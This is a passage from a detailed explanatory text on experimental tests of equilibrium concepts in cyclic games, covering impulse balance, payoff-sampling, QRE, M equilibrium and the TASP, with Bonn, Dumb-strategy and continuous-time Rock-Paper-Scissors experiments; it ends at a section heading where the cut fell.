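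In payoff-sampling equilibrium, which comes from Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, a player recalls six payoffs from each of their own strategies and picks the strategy with the larger total, without having to think about the opponent. In game 1, six payoffs from Down add up to between 54 and 60. Six from Up add up to 60 if Column played Left every time, but to 50 or less if Column played Right even once. Row therefore needs six Lefts in the Up sample, so *p*, the probability of Up, is very nearly *q*⁶, where *q* is the probability of Left. (Rare ties account for the difference.) Column's six payoffs from Right exceed any possible total from Left if even one of them is an 18, so *q* is very nearly (1 − *p*)⁶. The solution is about 0.07 for *p* and 0.64 for *q*.

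In **impulse balance equilibrium**, players look back at each round and feel pulled towards the other strategy if it would have paid more. The pull is as strong as the extra payoff they missed, with losses counted double. A loss is any shortfall below the payoff that the player could have guaranteed with a fixed choice. Row can guarantee 9 by playing Down, and Column can guarantee 8 with either strategy.

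To build in the double weight, Selten and Chmura halve every gain above the guaranteed level. Row's 10 becomes 9.5, while Column's 18 becomes 13 and Column's 9 becomes 8.5. A Row player who meets Right after choosing Up feels a pull of 9.5 towards Down. One who meets Left after choosing Down feels a pull of only 0.5 towards Up. The two balance on average when

9.5 × *p*(1 − *q*) = 0.5 × (1 − *p*)*q*.

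Column misses 5 by playing Left against Up and 0.5 by playing Right against Down, so Column's pulls balance when

5 × *pq* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

These equations give *p* = 0.068 and *q* = 0.580. The calculation uses no numbers estimated from the data, which is an advantage over QRE and the sampling rules. However, counting losses exactly double is also a choice, and Selten developed the concept after seeing pilot experiments, which he and Chmura left out of the comparison.

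The table compares the five predictions with play in game 1. Its last column gives each prediction's mean squared distance from observed play over all twelve games, using the figures first published. This distance is the squared gap between the observed and predicted shares of Up plus the squared gap for Left, averaged over groups and then over games.

| | Up, game 1 | Left, game 1 | Mean squared distance, 12 games |
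|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% | 0.032 |
| QRE (λ = 8.84) | 7% | 88% | 0.028 |
| Action-sampling | 6% | 66% | 0.012 |
| Payoff-sampling | 7% | 64% | 0.010 |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% | 0.010 |
| Observed | 8% | 69% | |

No theory that makes one prediction per game could score below about 0.006, because groups playing the same game differed. The three newer concepts come fairly close to that minimum. Each beat both Nash equilibrium and QRE in tests across all 108 groups, but the difference between impulse balance and payoff-sampling was not significant. Selten and Chmura found that QRE fitted significantly better than Nash equilibrium even though the two made nearly the same predictions, and they called that difference "substantially insignificant".

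The Nash prediction fit somewhat better in the second hundred rounds, when players had more experience, but it was still the least accurate of the five predictions.

### How much the departures cost

In Game 1, Column departed far from the equilibrium frequency but lost little by it. Column played Left 69% of the time instead of the equilibrium 91%. But with Row playing Up 8% of the time, Left paid Column only 0.13 points more than Right. Against the same average play by Row, a Column player who always chose Left would have gained about eight points over the whole session, or 13 cents, which is too little to reasonably expect students to notice.

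Row's departure looks much smaller, at one percentage point, yet Row had more to gain. Down earned about 2.4 points more than Up against Column's actual play. If Column had not reacted, always playing Down would have earned Row about 60 cents more over the 200 rounds, which is still a small part of €24.

The matching protocol may also matter. Selten and Chmura suggest that two people who play each other a hundred times worry about being predictable, which may push them towards equilibrium. They cite O'Neill's game, which used fixed partners, as a possible example.

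### The dispute over the ranking

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, reanalysed the Bonn data and found errors in the calculations. After they corrected these errors, Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst and the other four concepts did about equally well.

The largest problem, visible in the published numbers, is that Selten and Chmura misestimated QRE's precision (λ). This error explains most of QRE's poor showing in their study. They reported that QRE fits best at λ = 8.84, where its predictions nearly coincide with Nash equilibrium, but it fits much better at λ = 1. In game 1, players chose Up 8% of the time and Left 69%. QRE predicts 4% and 63% at λ = 1, compared with 7% and 88% at λ = 8.84. The lower value comes closer to average play in eleven of the twelve games and reduces the mean squared distance over all twelve from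 0.028 to 0.011, about the same as for the three newer concepts.

Brunner and colleagues also objected that impulse balance includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, while its rivals do not. Using data from other experiments, they added loss aversion to QRE and the two sampling concepts, and all three then outperformed impulse balance. This suggests that the double weight on losses, rather than the balancing of impulses, may explain much of impulse balance's success. Selten and Chmura had tried something similar on their own data in 2008, applying the sampling concepts and Nash equilibrium to payoffs with halved gains. This made the fit worse, which is evidence against that explanation, but they didn't try it with QRE.

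*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games: Reply* (Selten, Chmura and Goerg, 2011) accepts the corrections, and Selten and Chmura say in it that they "deeply regret their computational mistakes". But the reply does not accept that the four concepts were equally good. It concludes that both sampling concepts still performed better than QRE, and that impulse balance performed at least as well as QRE without needing an estimated parameter.

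Both sides agree on where Nash equilibrium ranks, and the data clearly support them. The order of the other concepts matters less than the exchange might suggest. Their scores differ by about 0.002, while differences between groups playing the same game contribute 0.006, so another set of twelve games could easily change the order.

The Bonn experiment allows a sharper comparison because its games came in pairs. Selten and Chmura made each non-constant-sum game by adding a fixed amount to some payoffs in a constant-sum game. This left every best response unchanged, so Nash equilibrium, QRE and action-sampling predict identical play in both games of a pair. Row nevertheless played Up more often in the altered game in five of the six pairs, by about four percentage points on average over all six. Impulse balance predicts an increase in all six. Generosity could also explain the increase, because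 the added payoff gives Column more whenever Row plays Up, and students in a pilot game had reported trying to cooperate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Generalized impulse balance*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2014) later extended the concept to games with three strategies per player. Its predictions were closer to the data than those of Nash equilibrium in all 26 games they ran. The earlier success was therefore not limited to games with two choices, but Nash equilibrium was the one competitor already generally considered weak.

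### Predicting a region instead of a point

All five concepts predict one exact pair of shares for each game. M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, instead predicts a region of possible pairs. It assumes that players choose strategies more often if they believe those strategies pay more, and that their beliefs, though possibly wrong, rank the strategies in the same order as the payoffs they actually face. It has no precision parameter to estimate and does not require players to know each other's frequencies.

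In the region for the 9-to-1 game, Row plays Heads between 50% and 100% of the time and Column plays Heads between 10% and 50% of the time. If Row plays Heads more than half the time, Tails pays Column more, so Column must play Heads less than half the time. Column must also play Heads more than 10% of the time for Row to prefer Heads. Row cannot play Heads less than half the time, because Column would then favour Heads, and Row would have to favour Heads too. The region covers a fifth of all possible pairs of shares. The Nash equilibrium is at one corner and the centroid at another, and every pair in the QRE table above lies inside the region or on its edge.

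The region captures the own-payoff data well. In the Caltech games, 15 of the 16 sets of group averages fall inside the relevant region, and the exception is a group in game D that played Heads 46% of the time as Row. The Bonn data fit less well. Average play falls outside the region in four of the twelve games, though only barely in one of them, and QRE cannot match those averages at any value of λ. In game 7, the altered version of game 1, Row played Up 14% of the time. Right pays Column more than Left whenever Up's share is above 9%, but Column still chose Left 56% of the time. Impulse balance allows such play, and it predicts 10% Up and 63% Left for game 7. When groups behave differently, their average can fall outside the region even if every group is inside it, so group-level data would make a fairer test.

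Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium in new experiments in which subjects chose strategies and stated their beliefs about the opponent. Some of the games had only one Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies, but several M equilibria. Their main contribution to the study of mixed play is to separate beliefs from choices, which cannot be done using choice frequencies alone.

Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, start from the same exponential formula as logit QRE, which physicists know as the Boltzmann weight. They give each player a temperature *T*, with cold players behaving more rationally than hot ones. They object that a single player using the ordinary formula picks one strategy with certainty at zero temperature, whereas a mixed equilibrium needs randomness even from rational players. Their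 replacement is

*p* = *p*\* + (*C* − *p*\*) × exp(−Δ/*kT*),

where *p*\* is the Nash share, Δ is the size of the difference between the expected payoffs of the two strategies, *k* is a fixed scaling factor and *C* is either 0 or 1. At zero temperature, with any difference in payoffs, *p* equals the Nash share.

QRE already solves the problem Madadi Asl and Sadeghi raise. Because each player responds to the other's errors, the two shares approach the Nash mix as the errors disappear. Unlike QRE, the new formula does not predict the own-payoff effect without a further assumption. Δ measures how far apart the two payoffs are but not which is larger, and *C* can move the share in either direction, so a higher prize for Heads could go with more Heads or with less. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi do let people in the two roles have different temperatures, which could help describe players who differ in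 how carefully they choose.

The paper uses matching pennies only as an example. Its data come from students at a Dutch university who divided 100 points, worth one euro, with another person. In the Dictator game the other person had to accept, and in the Ultimatum game a refusal left both with nothing. Temperatures estimated from one game predicted the distribution of offers in the other fairly well. Neither game is cyclic, so the fit is not direct evidence of how people mix strategies.

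## Rock-Paper-Scissors with a fourth strategy

The theories that Selten and Chmura compared all assume that play settles, and differ only in where they predict it will settle. But in some cyclic games, play may never settle, even when people learn sensibly from experience. Average play then depends on the path their choices follow, and can be far from the equilibrium.

### Shapley's game

Shapley's 1964 game was the first example. In a simple version, two players, Row and Column, each pick a number from 1 to 3. If the numbers match, Row earns 2 and Column earns 1. If Column's number is one higher (counting 1 as one higher than 3), Column earns 2 and Row earns 1. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium, both play each number a third of the time and earn 1 on average.

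If both players start at 1, Column gains by moving to 2, and Row then gains by following. Column moves on to 3, and after six moves both players are back at 1. This path avoids the combinations that pay nothing, so together they earn 3 a round instead of the 2 they would earn in equilibrium.

Under fictitious play, players respond to the opponent's whole record, so the longer the history, the more rounds it takes to change their response. In this game, each stage of the cycle eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so a run of ten rounds is followed by runs of about 25, 65 and 165. The share of all rounds so far in which Column has played each number keeps swinging between roughly 2% and 85%. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, attribute the failure to converge in Shapley's game to this exponential lengthening.

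### The average over a cycle

Best-response dynamics describe the same kind of learning at a steady pace. Write *x* for the population mix and *b*(*x*) for the best response to it. The mix changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *b*(*x*) − *x*.

In a model of a large group, a small, fixed fraction of people reconsider at each moment and switch to the strategy with the highest current payoff. If that strategy is Paper, its share grows and the other shares shrink in proportion to their size.

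In a Rock-Paper-Scissors game that pays 120 for a win, 90 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the equilibrium of one third each is unstable because a win pays less than twice a tie. Suppose 9/13 of the group plays Rock, 1/13 plays Paper and 3/13 plays Scissors. Rock and Paper both earn 90, but Paper earns more than Rock as soon as its share rises. Paper keeps growing until Rock is down to 3/13 and Scissors to 1/13. At that point Scissors earns as much as Paper and starts to grow instead. Rock grows after Scissors, which returns the group to its starting shares.

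This closed path is a Shapley polygon, in this case a triangle, and best-response dynamics approach it from almost any starting mix. The TASP is the average mix over one lap. If a lap takes time *T*, adding up all the changes along it gives

*x*(*T*) − *x*(0) = ∫ *b*(*x*) d*t* − ∫ *x* d*t*.

The left side is zero because the lap ends where it began, so the two integrals are equal. Dividing both by *T* shows that the average mix equals the average best response. At almost every moment the best response is a single strategy, so each strategy's average share is the fraction of the lap during which it is the best response.

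Timing the sides of the polygon is therefore enough to find the TASP. While Paper is the best response, the combined share of the other strategies decays exponentially from 12/13 to 4/13, which takes ln 3, or about 1.1, units of time. The other two sides take equally long, so the TASP is one third each. This matches the equilibrium, although the mix itself never gets closer to it than shares of 46%, 38% and 15%.

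### Learning with forgetting and noise

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, worked out when learners would produce this average. They studied "monocyclic" games, in which exactly one reply to each strategy earns more than copying it. They proved that if such a game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy but gives a lower payoff than a tie, the equilibrium is unstable and best-response dynamics from almost all starting points approach a single Shapley polygon.

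In weighted fictitious play, players can gradually forget old rounds. The latest round has weight 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on. If δ is 1, players forget nothing, runs of the same strategy get longer and average play never converges. If δ is slightly below 1, old rounds fade, beliefs cycle at a constant speed and average play converges. That average approaches the TASP as δ approaches 1 and the noise in players' choices (such as logit noise) approaches zero.

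These results are about limits, for a large population whose members all hold the same beliefs. Benaïm and colleagues concede that experimental estimates of noise and forgetting are not close to the limiting values. They reply that learning also leads to Nash equilibrium only in a limit, so anyone who dismisses the TASP on these grounds should dismiss Nash equilibrium as well. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it also means that the play of noisy subjects can be far from either prediction.

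The TASP is often close to the equilibrium because the polygon surrounds it, so departures in opposite directions largely cancel. In one example with unequal payoffs from Benaïm and colleagues, the two differ by less than four percentage points for every strategy. An experimenter who looked only at averages could therefore mistake cycling for equilibrium play. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this happened in price-setting experiments, and they proposed a clearer test that adds a fourth strategy, common in equilibrium but absent from the cycle. In their example, the equilibrium share of that strategy is 85% and its TASP share is zero.

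### How Dumb can be a good choice

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins ran this test with two games, one unstable and one stable, of a type that Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer had introduced in 1992. The table shows a player's payoff in experimental francs for each choice (rows) against each choice by the partner (columns). Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the unstable game and the second is for the stable one.

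| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 / 60 | 0 | 120 / 150 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 / 150 | 90 / 60 | 0 | 20 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 / 150 | 90 / 60 | 20 |
| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Some other strategy pays more than Dumb against any single choice the partner makes. Paper does better against Rock, for instance, and every other strategy does better against Dumb itself. A later paper, *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2014), describes Dumb as "never a best response", but this is true only against a single fixed choice. Dumb has positive weight in the equilibrium, which would be impossible if it were never a best response to any mix of strategies.

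Dumb is useful against a partner who is hard to predict. If the partner plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, each of those three earns 70 on average, while Dumb earns a certain 90. But Dumb earns 0 against itself. If a share *k* of the group plays Dumb and the other three strategies are equally common, Dumb earns 90(1 − *k*) on average and each of the others earns 70(1 − *k*) + 20*k*. These are equal when *k* = 1/2. Both versions therefore have the same equilibrium, with probability 1/2 on Dumb and 1/6 on each of the others, and every strategy earns 45 on average.

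The versions differ in how play changes when Rock, Paper and Scissors are not equally common, so that one of them may pay more than Dumb. In the stable version, a win pays 2.5 times as much as a tie. The cycles among the three strategies shrink, their shares even out, and Dumb's share rises to one half. In the unstable version, a win pays only a third more than a tie, so the cycles widen. One of the three is then always a better choice than Dumb, and Dumb's share falls to zero as play approaches the triangle described above. The TASP is one third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors, and zero for Dumb.

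However, the incentive to give up Dumb is weak. At every point on the triangle, the current best response earns 90, the same as Dumb. If 10% of the group still play Dumb while the rest are on the triangle, the best response beats Dumb by only 2 francs. A player who knew the average mix but couldn't follow the cycle would do better with Dumb, earning 90 instead of 70. The prediction that Dumb disappears therefore depends on players tracking the cycle and responding to very small differences in payoff.

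### Twelve sessions and four treatments

Cason and colleagues ran 12 sessions at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, each with 12 randomly matched students. A tornado warning ended one session after 70 of its 80 rounds. In every round, the students also estimated how likely their partner was to make each choice, and earned up to 10 francs for accuracy.

The four treatments paired each version of the game with each exchange rate, and each treatment had three sessions. A hundred francs were worth $5 at high pay and $2 at low pay. Higher stakes should make people choose more carefully, but the predicted effect on Dumb's share depends on the theory. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% Dumb in all four treatments. Quantal response equilibrium predicts a share between 25% and 50% that rises with pay and is the same in both versions. The TASP hypothesis predicts that higher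 pay will lower Dumb's share in the unstable version and raise it in the stable one.

| | Dumb, all rounds | Dumb, last five rounds | Nash equilibrium | Learning without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 26.3% | 35.6% | 50% | 0% |
| Unstable, low pay | 36.8% | 43.9% | 50% | 0% |
| Stable, high pay | 37.8% | 42.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Stable, low pay | 42.0% | 42.8% | 50% | 50% |

Students played Dumb least in the unstable version with high pay, as the TASP hypothesis predicts. At high pay, Dumb's share was 11.5 percentage points lower in the unstable version than in the stable one. Neither Nash equilibrium nor quantal response equilibrium can explain this gap. Higher pay also lowered Dumb's share slightly in the stable version, but the difference was not significant. Both learning theory and quantal response equilibrium predict a rise in that case.

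The evidence for the main difference is moderately strong. Cason and colleagues estimated the long-run share of Dumb in each treatment and tested the difference between the stable and unstable versions. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.028 at high pay and 0.121 at low pay. But students in a session influence one another, so each treatment has only three independent groups. Even if all three unstable sessions had less Dumb than all three stable ones, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20.

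In six longer sessions, each with 160 rounds at high pay, students again played Dumb less in the unstable version. Its estimated long-run share was about 32% in that version and 56% in the stable one (*p* = 0.035). The stability of the equilibrium therefore probably does affect how people play.

The TASP predicts the actual frequencies much less well. Cason and colleagues write in their published abstract that subjects played Dumb too frequently in all treatments. That is true relative to the TASP's prediction of zero, but in the stable version, where learning should lead to a frequency of one half, subjects played Dumb too rarely. In the unstable version, Dumb became more common over time instead of disappearing, and its share was still between 33% and 40% in the second half of the longer sessions.

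Their 2014 paper reports that the TASP explained average play slightly better than Nash equilibrium did in the most favourable treatment. However, the plain distance between observed and predicted shares was smaller for Nash equilibrium (0.28) than for the TASP (0.31). Neither prediction was close to average play, which was 23% Rock, 23% Paper, 28% Scissors and 26% Dumb. These shares are only 0.05 from the centroid, the average expected if people chose at random.

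Avoiding Dumb also cost these students money. Against the average mix in this treatment, Dumb earned about 66 francs a round and Rock, the next best choice, about 59. If the others had not changed their play, a student who always played Dumb would have earned some 7 francs a round more than the group average, or about $3.50 over the ten rounds that counted for payment. The group still averaged roughly 59 francs a round, compared with 45 in equilibrium, because avoiding Dumb made it rarer for both players to choose it and earn nothing.

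### Whether students learned as the theory assumes

The students' stated beliefs give the TASP some support. Averaged over three of the treatments, beliefs changed about 24% less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first. In the unstable version with high pay, they changed only 2% less. Students in that treatment were apparently still revising their expectations while the others were settling down.

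The students' beliefs also influenced their choices, but not by much. In the unstable version, students chose Dumb 41% of the time when it was the best response to the beliefs they had just stated, and 26% of the time when it wasn't. After about 20 rounds, Dumb was usually the best response to the group's average play, which may explain why beliefs never moved decisively towards the cycle.

The estimates of noise are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the unstable version, cycles persist only if the precision parameter λ is above about 0.17, with payoffs measured in francs. Below that value, noisy learning should lead to the same frequencies in both versions. Cason and colleagues estimated average values of λ between 0.01 and 0.07, and the estimates did not rise systematically with pay. With that much noise, players in a quantal response equilibrium would choose Dumb 27% to 34% of the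 time in either version. That range fits play in the unstable version with high pay fairly well, but students in the stable version played Dumb more often.

Cason and colleagues also fitted experience-weighted attraction, a learning model that includes fictitious play as a special case. One parameter is the weight people give to payoffs they would have received from other choices. This weight is 1 in fictitious play, but their estimates were between 0 and 0.11. James Bland, in *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, re-estimated the model with Bayesian methods, allowing every parameter to differ between people, and still found an average weight of 0.07.

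So the students seem to have relied more on repeating whatever had paid them well, which economists call reinforcement learning, than on working out best responses. But reinforcement learning doesn't explain the results either. When Cason and colleagues simulated it, Dumb rose to 30–35% in both versions, with no difference between them. The students' play did differ between the versions, as the theory of unstable learning had predicted, even though they don't appear to learn in the way the theory assumes.

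### Looking for cycles in the same data

The 2010 paper reported no evidence of cycles. Wang (2013) looked for them in *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments* using angular momentum, a measure borrowed from physics. Each round's mix of strategies is a point in space, and each pair of successive points spans an area with the centroid. Wang counted the area as positive if the mix had turned in one direction and negative if in the other. If movements in the two directions balance, the average signed area is zero.

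Average rotation differed significantly from zero in all four treatments and ran from Rock to Paper to Scissors, as expected if players best respond. It was strongest in the unstable version with high pay, at 12.2 on Wang's scale, against 8.7 in the stable version with high pay and 7.9 and 6.6 in the two low-pay treatments. It was also most persistent there, hardly changing between the two halves of the session, whereas it fell by more than three quarters in the unstable version with low pay.

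The rotation is further evidence that students responded to one another. It is weaker evidence of instability, because play also rotates as it spirals in towards a stable equilibrium, and the errors of 12 students can keep pushing it back out. The difference in the rotation's strength between the two high-pay treatments was not clearly significant. The rotation was also slow. Even where it was strongest, it would take about 46 rounds to sweep out an area as large as the Shapley triangle, so a session had time for fewer than two laps of that size, or for more small ones.

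Wang recommends rechecking the data from 1999, when John Van Huyck and colleagues ran games of this type and also saw no cycles. A cycle that is invisible in a plot of choices over time may show up in the sum of hundreds of small movements.

### Computing which cycles are stable

Applying the TASP to other games requires knowing which cycles learning can follow. The proofs by Benaïm and colleagues cover monocyclic games, and the games with Dumb required a separate argument. With more strategies there may be several Shapley polygons, or learning may be chaotic.

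Biggar and Papadimitriou found a test for games with any number of players and strategies. It starts from a proposed cycle of moves and tracks the total each strategy would have earned so far. For each stage of the cycle, a matrix converts the totals at the start into the totals at the end. Multiplying these matrices gives the matrix for the whole cycle.

The cycle is stable if this matrix has one dominant eigenvalue and if using its eigenvector as the starting totals reproduces the moves in the right order, with some time spent at every stage. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1, and each lap of fictitious play lasts that many times as long as the one before, or about 270 times as long in the version of Shapley's game above. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, a standard evolutionary model in which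 strategies that earn more than average spread.

A shortcut avoids the need for exact payoffs. A cycle with more than four steps is stable if, at every point on it, any player who moves off the cycle lowers their own payoff. Shapley's cycle meets this condition. Ordinary two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors does not, because a losing player can improve by switching to either a tie or a win, so it needs the full test.

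Cycles with exactly four steps, as in matching pennies, are an exception. Their laps do not keep growing by a constant factor, and average play under fictitious play converges to the Nash equilibrium. The kind of unstable learning Shapley described therefore can't explain the own-payoff effect in games with two choices per player.

The test checks a cycle that someone has already proposed. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle in a large game, or even to tell whether one exists.

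## Rock-Paper-Scissors in continuous time

Wang had to add up hundreds of small movements to find any rotation in the games with Dumb. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins designed their next experiment so that any cycles would be visible on a graph. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, students could change strategy at any moment, saw what every strategy was currently earning, and each played against the whole group at once.

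They also chose payoffs that would separate the competing predictions of average play. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the Nash equilibrium, the centroid and the TASP (the average over one lap of the Shapley polygon) all give each strategy a frequency of one third, so average play can't distinguish between them.

### Three games with the same equilibrium

Students chose between strategies labelled A, B and C. In the first two games these are Rock, Paper and Scissors, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. In the third game the order is reversed, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table shows a player's payoff for each choice against each choice by others.

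| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unstable game:** A | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| B | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| **Stable game:** A | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| B | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 24 | 96 | 36 |
| **Mirrored unstable game:** A | 60 | 72 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 72 | 0 | 60 |

All three games have the same equilibrium, with 25% A, 25% B and 50% C. In the unstable game, A earns 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 66 = 48 against that mix. B and C also earn 48, and so does every strategy in the other two games.

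In the unstable game, a win pays 6 to 12 points more than a tie, and a loss pays 30 to 60 points less. In the stable game, a win pays 30 to 60 points more than a tie, and a loss pays 6 to 12 points less. Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer proved in 1995 that best-response dynamics are unstable in such games if the product of the three losses, measured relative to a tie, exceeds the product of the three gains. In the unstable game, the product of the losses is 108,000 and the product of the gains is 864. These values are reversed in the stable game.

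### Finding the TASP

In the unstable game, best-response dynamics approach a Shapley triangle. Its corners, written as the shares of A, B and C, are

(0.694, 0.028, 0.278), (0.156, 0.781, 0.063) and (0.018, 0.089, 0.893).

B is the best response on the way from the first corner to the second, C from the second to the third, and A from the third back to the first. As in the games with Dumb, a strategy's average share equals the fraction of the lap during which it is the best response, and the other strategies' shares decay exponentially in the meantime. The three sides therefore take

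- ln(0.694/0.156) = 1.49 while B is the best response and A's share is falling,
- ln(0.781/0.089) = 2.17 while C is the best response and B's share is falling,
- ln(0.893/0.278) = 1.17 while A is the best response and C's share is falling.

One lap of the Shapley triangle takes 4.83 units of time, so the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) is 24% A, 31% B and 45% C. In the mirrored game, the shares of A and B swap. The stable game has no Shapley triangle, and average play under best-response dynamics approaches the Nash equilibrium.

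The TASP differs from the equilibrium by only one, six and five percentage points in the frequencies of the three actions, so telling them apart requires precise averages. Payoffs provide another test, because a group moving round the triangle would earn about 51.1 on average, compared with 48 in equilibrium. It would earn more because it spends much of its time near the corners, where ties are common and pay 60.

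### The experiment

Students at the same two universities as before took part in 11 sessions, in groups of eight. Each session had 25 paid periods of 180 seconds, in five blocks of five, and the game and the rules for adjusting changed between blocks. Cason and colleagues ran each combination of game and rules in six sessions. Students earned about $25 for 100 minutes.

Each student saw a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. Clicking a corner selected that strategy, and clicking inside the triangle selected a mixture. Colours showed how much each point would earn against the group's current mix, so a student could find the best response without arithmetic by looking for the hottest colour.

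Students played under four sets of rules. With slow adjustment, a student's mixture moved steadily towards the point they had clicked, taking ten seconds to travel from one corner to another. With instant adjustment, it jumped there at once. The colours updated five times a second in both treatments. The two discrete treatments divided the period into 20 rounds of nine seconds, and the colours showed payoffs against the group's mix in the previous round. Students could choose mixtures in one discrete treatment, but only A, B or C in the other. They played the mirrored game only with slow adjustment, which the experimenters expected to produce the clearest cycles.

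### Average play

| | A | B | C | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, all games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| TASP, mirrored game | 31.0% | 24.2% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| Stable, slow | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Stable, instant | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |
| Stable, discrete with mixtures | 24.2% | 29.4% | 46.4% | 48.0 |
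| Stable, discrete without mixtures | 24.7% | 32.0% | 43.3% | 47.6 |
| Unstable, slow | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Unstable, instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
| Unstable, discrete with mixtures | 22.5% | 34.2% | 43.3% | 49.7 |
| Unstable, discrete without mixtures | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% | 50.7 |
| Mirrored, slow | 30.3% | 24.0% | 45.7% | 48.8 |

A joint test of the three shares rejects Nash equilibrium at the 5% level in all nine treatments, even the stable game with slow adjustment, where no share is more than 1.5 percentage points from the prediction. Most departures are small. Of the 27 shares, 19 are within five points of equilibrium, and the largest departure is nine points.

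These departures also reduced earnings only slightly in most treatments. In the unstable game with discrete mixtures, where the departure was nine points, a student who always played C against the average mix would have earned about 50.6, only one point more than the group did. The exception was the stable game without mixtures, where students played C too rarely. Always playing C there would have earned about 52.2, nearly 10% more than the group's 47.6.

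In the unstable and mirrored games, all 15 shares depart from equilibrium toward the TASP. The joint test rejects the TASP in two of the five treatments, slow adjustment and discrete mixtures, both in the unstable game. Average play is closer to the TASP than to the Nash equilibrium in every treatment except the unstable game with slow adjustment. This exception is awkward for the TASP because slow adjustment best matches the assumptions of best-response dynamics.

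Payoffs were significantly above 48 in all five of these treatments, and significantly higher in the unstable game than in the stable game under every set of rules. Nash equilibrium predicts no difference between the games, and random play at the centroid would produce a lower payoff in the unstable game (46.7) than in the stable one (49.3). The payoffs support the TASP's qualitative prediction, but they were significantly below 51.1 in four of the five treatments. They were closer to 51.1 than to 48 in three treatments, although Cason and colleagues count four.

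Playing against the whole group may itself bring average play closer to equilibrium. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, tested two other games, varying the matching protocol, the timing and whether subjects could choose explicit mixtures. Nash equilibrium predicted play relatively well when subjects faced the whole group. In every treatment, it also predicted play better than maximin, the mix with the highest worst-case payoff.

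### Counting cycles

With slow adjustment, the cycles are easy to see. In one three-minute period of the unstable game, the group's mix went round the equilibrium ten times. To measure such movement, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle, made up of all mixes with exactly 25% A and less than 25% B. They counted how often the group crossed this "tripwire" in each direction and defined the cycle rotation index as

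(counterclockwise crossings − clockwise crossings) / (all crossings).

An index of 1 means that every crossing of the tripwire was counterclockwise, −1 that every crossing was clockwise, and 0 that the two directions balanced. If students respond to payoffs, the unstable and stable games should produce counterclockwise cycles. C is overused on the tripwire, so A, which beats C, should be becoming more common there.

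Cason and colleagues measured the size of the cycles separately, because a tiny circle and a large one can have the same index. They summed the squared distances of the three shares from their equilibrium values. This sum averages 0.187 along the Shapley triangle.

| | Rotation index | Mean squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, slow | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Stable, instant | 0.64 | 0.039 |
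| Stable, discrete with mixtures | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.048 |
| Stable, discrete without mixtures | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.093 |
| Unstable, slow | 1.00 | 0.044 |
| Unstable, instant | 0.92 | 0.112 |
| Unstable, discrete with mixtures | 0.78 | 0.089 |
| Unstable, discrete without mixtures | 0.68 | 0.129 |
| Mirrored, slow | −0.94 | 0.048 |

In the unstable game with slow adjustment, groups crossed the tripwire counterclockwise 8.3 times a period, or about once every 22 seconds, and practically never clockwise. In the mirrored game, which reversed the payoffs, they crossed it 8.5 times clockwise and 0.3 times counterclockwise. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the experiment that students were following payoffs, because if they had just liked moving round the screen in one direction, the cycle would not have reversed.

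Under every set of rules, groups were significantly further from equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable game, as the theory of unstable learning predicts. But even in the unstable game, the cycles were significantly smaller than the Shapley triangle.

In the stable game, cycles should die out. They usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last, but with continuous adjustment the squared distance surprisingly levelled off at about 0.01. A group would be at that distance if, for example, it played one strategy seven percentage points too often and another seven points too rarely. A 2006 working paper by Jim Engle-Warnick and Ed Hopkins had already found signs of cycling in both a stable and an unstable game played by fixed pairs.

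In the discrete games without mixtures, chance alone would produce part of the large distances from equilibrium. Eight people who choose independently with the equilibrium probabilities will rarely split exactly two, two and four. Their mean squared distance from equilibrium would be (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5)/8, or 0.078. Random choice would therefore produce most of the 0.093 in the stable game, but the 0.129 in the unstable game is well above what it would produce.

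### Cycles in the discrete stable games

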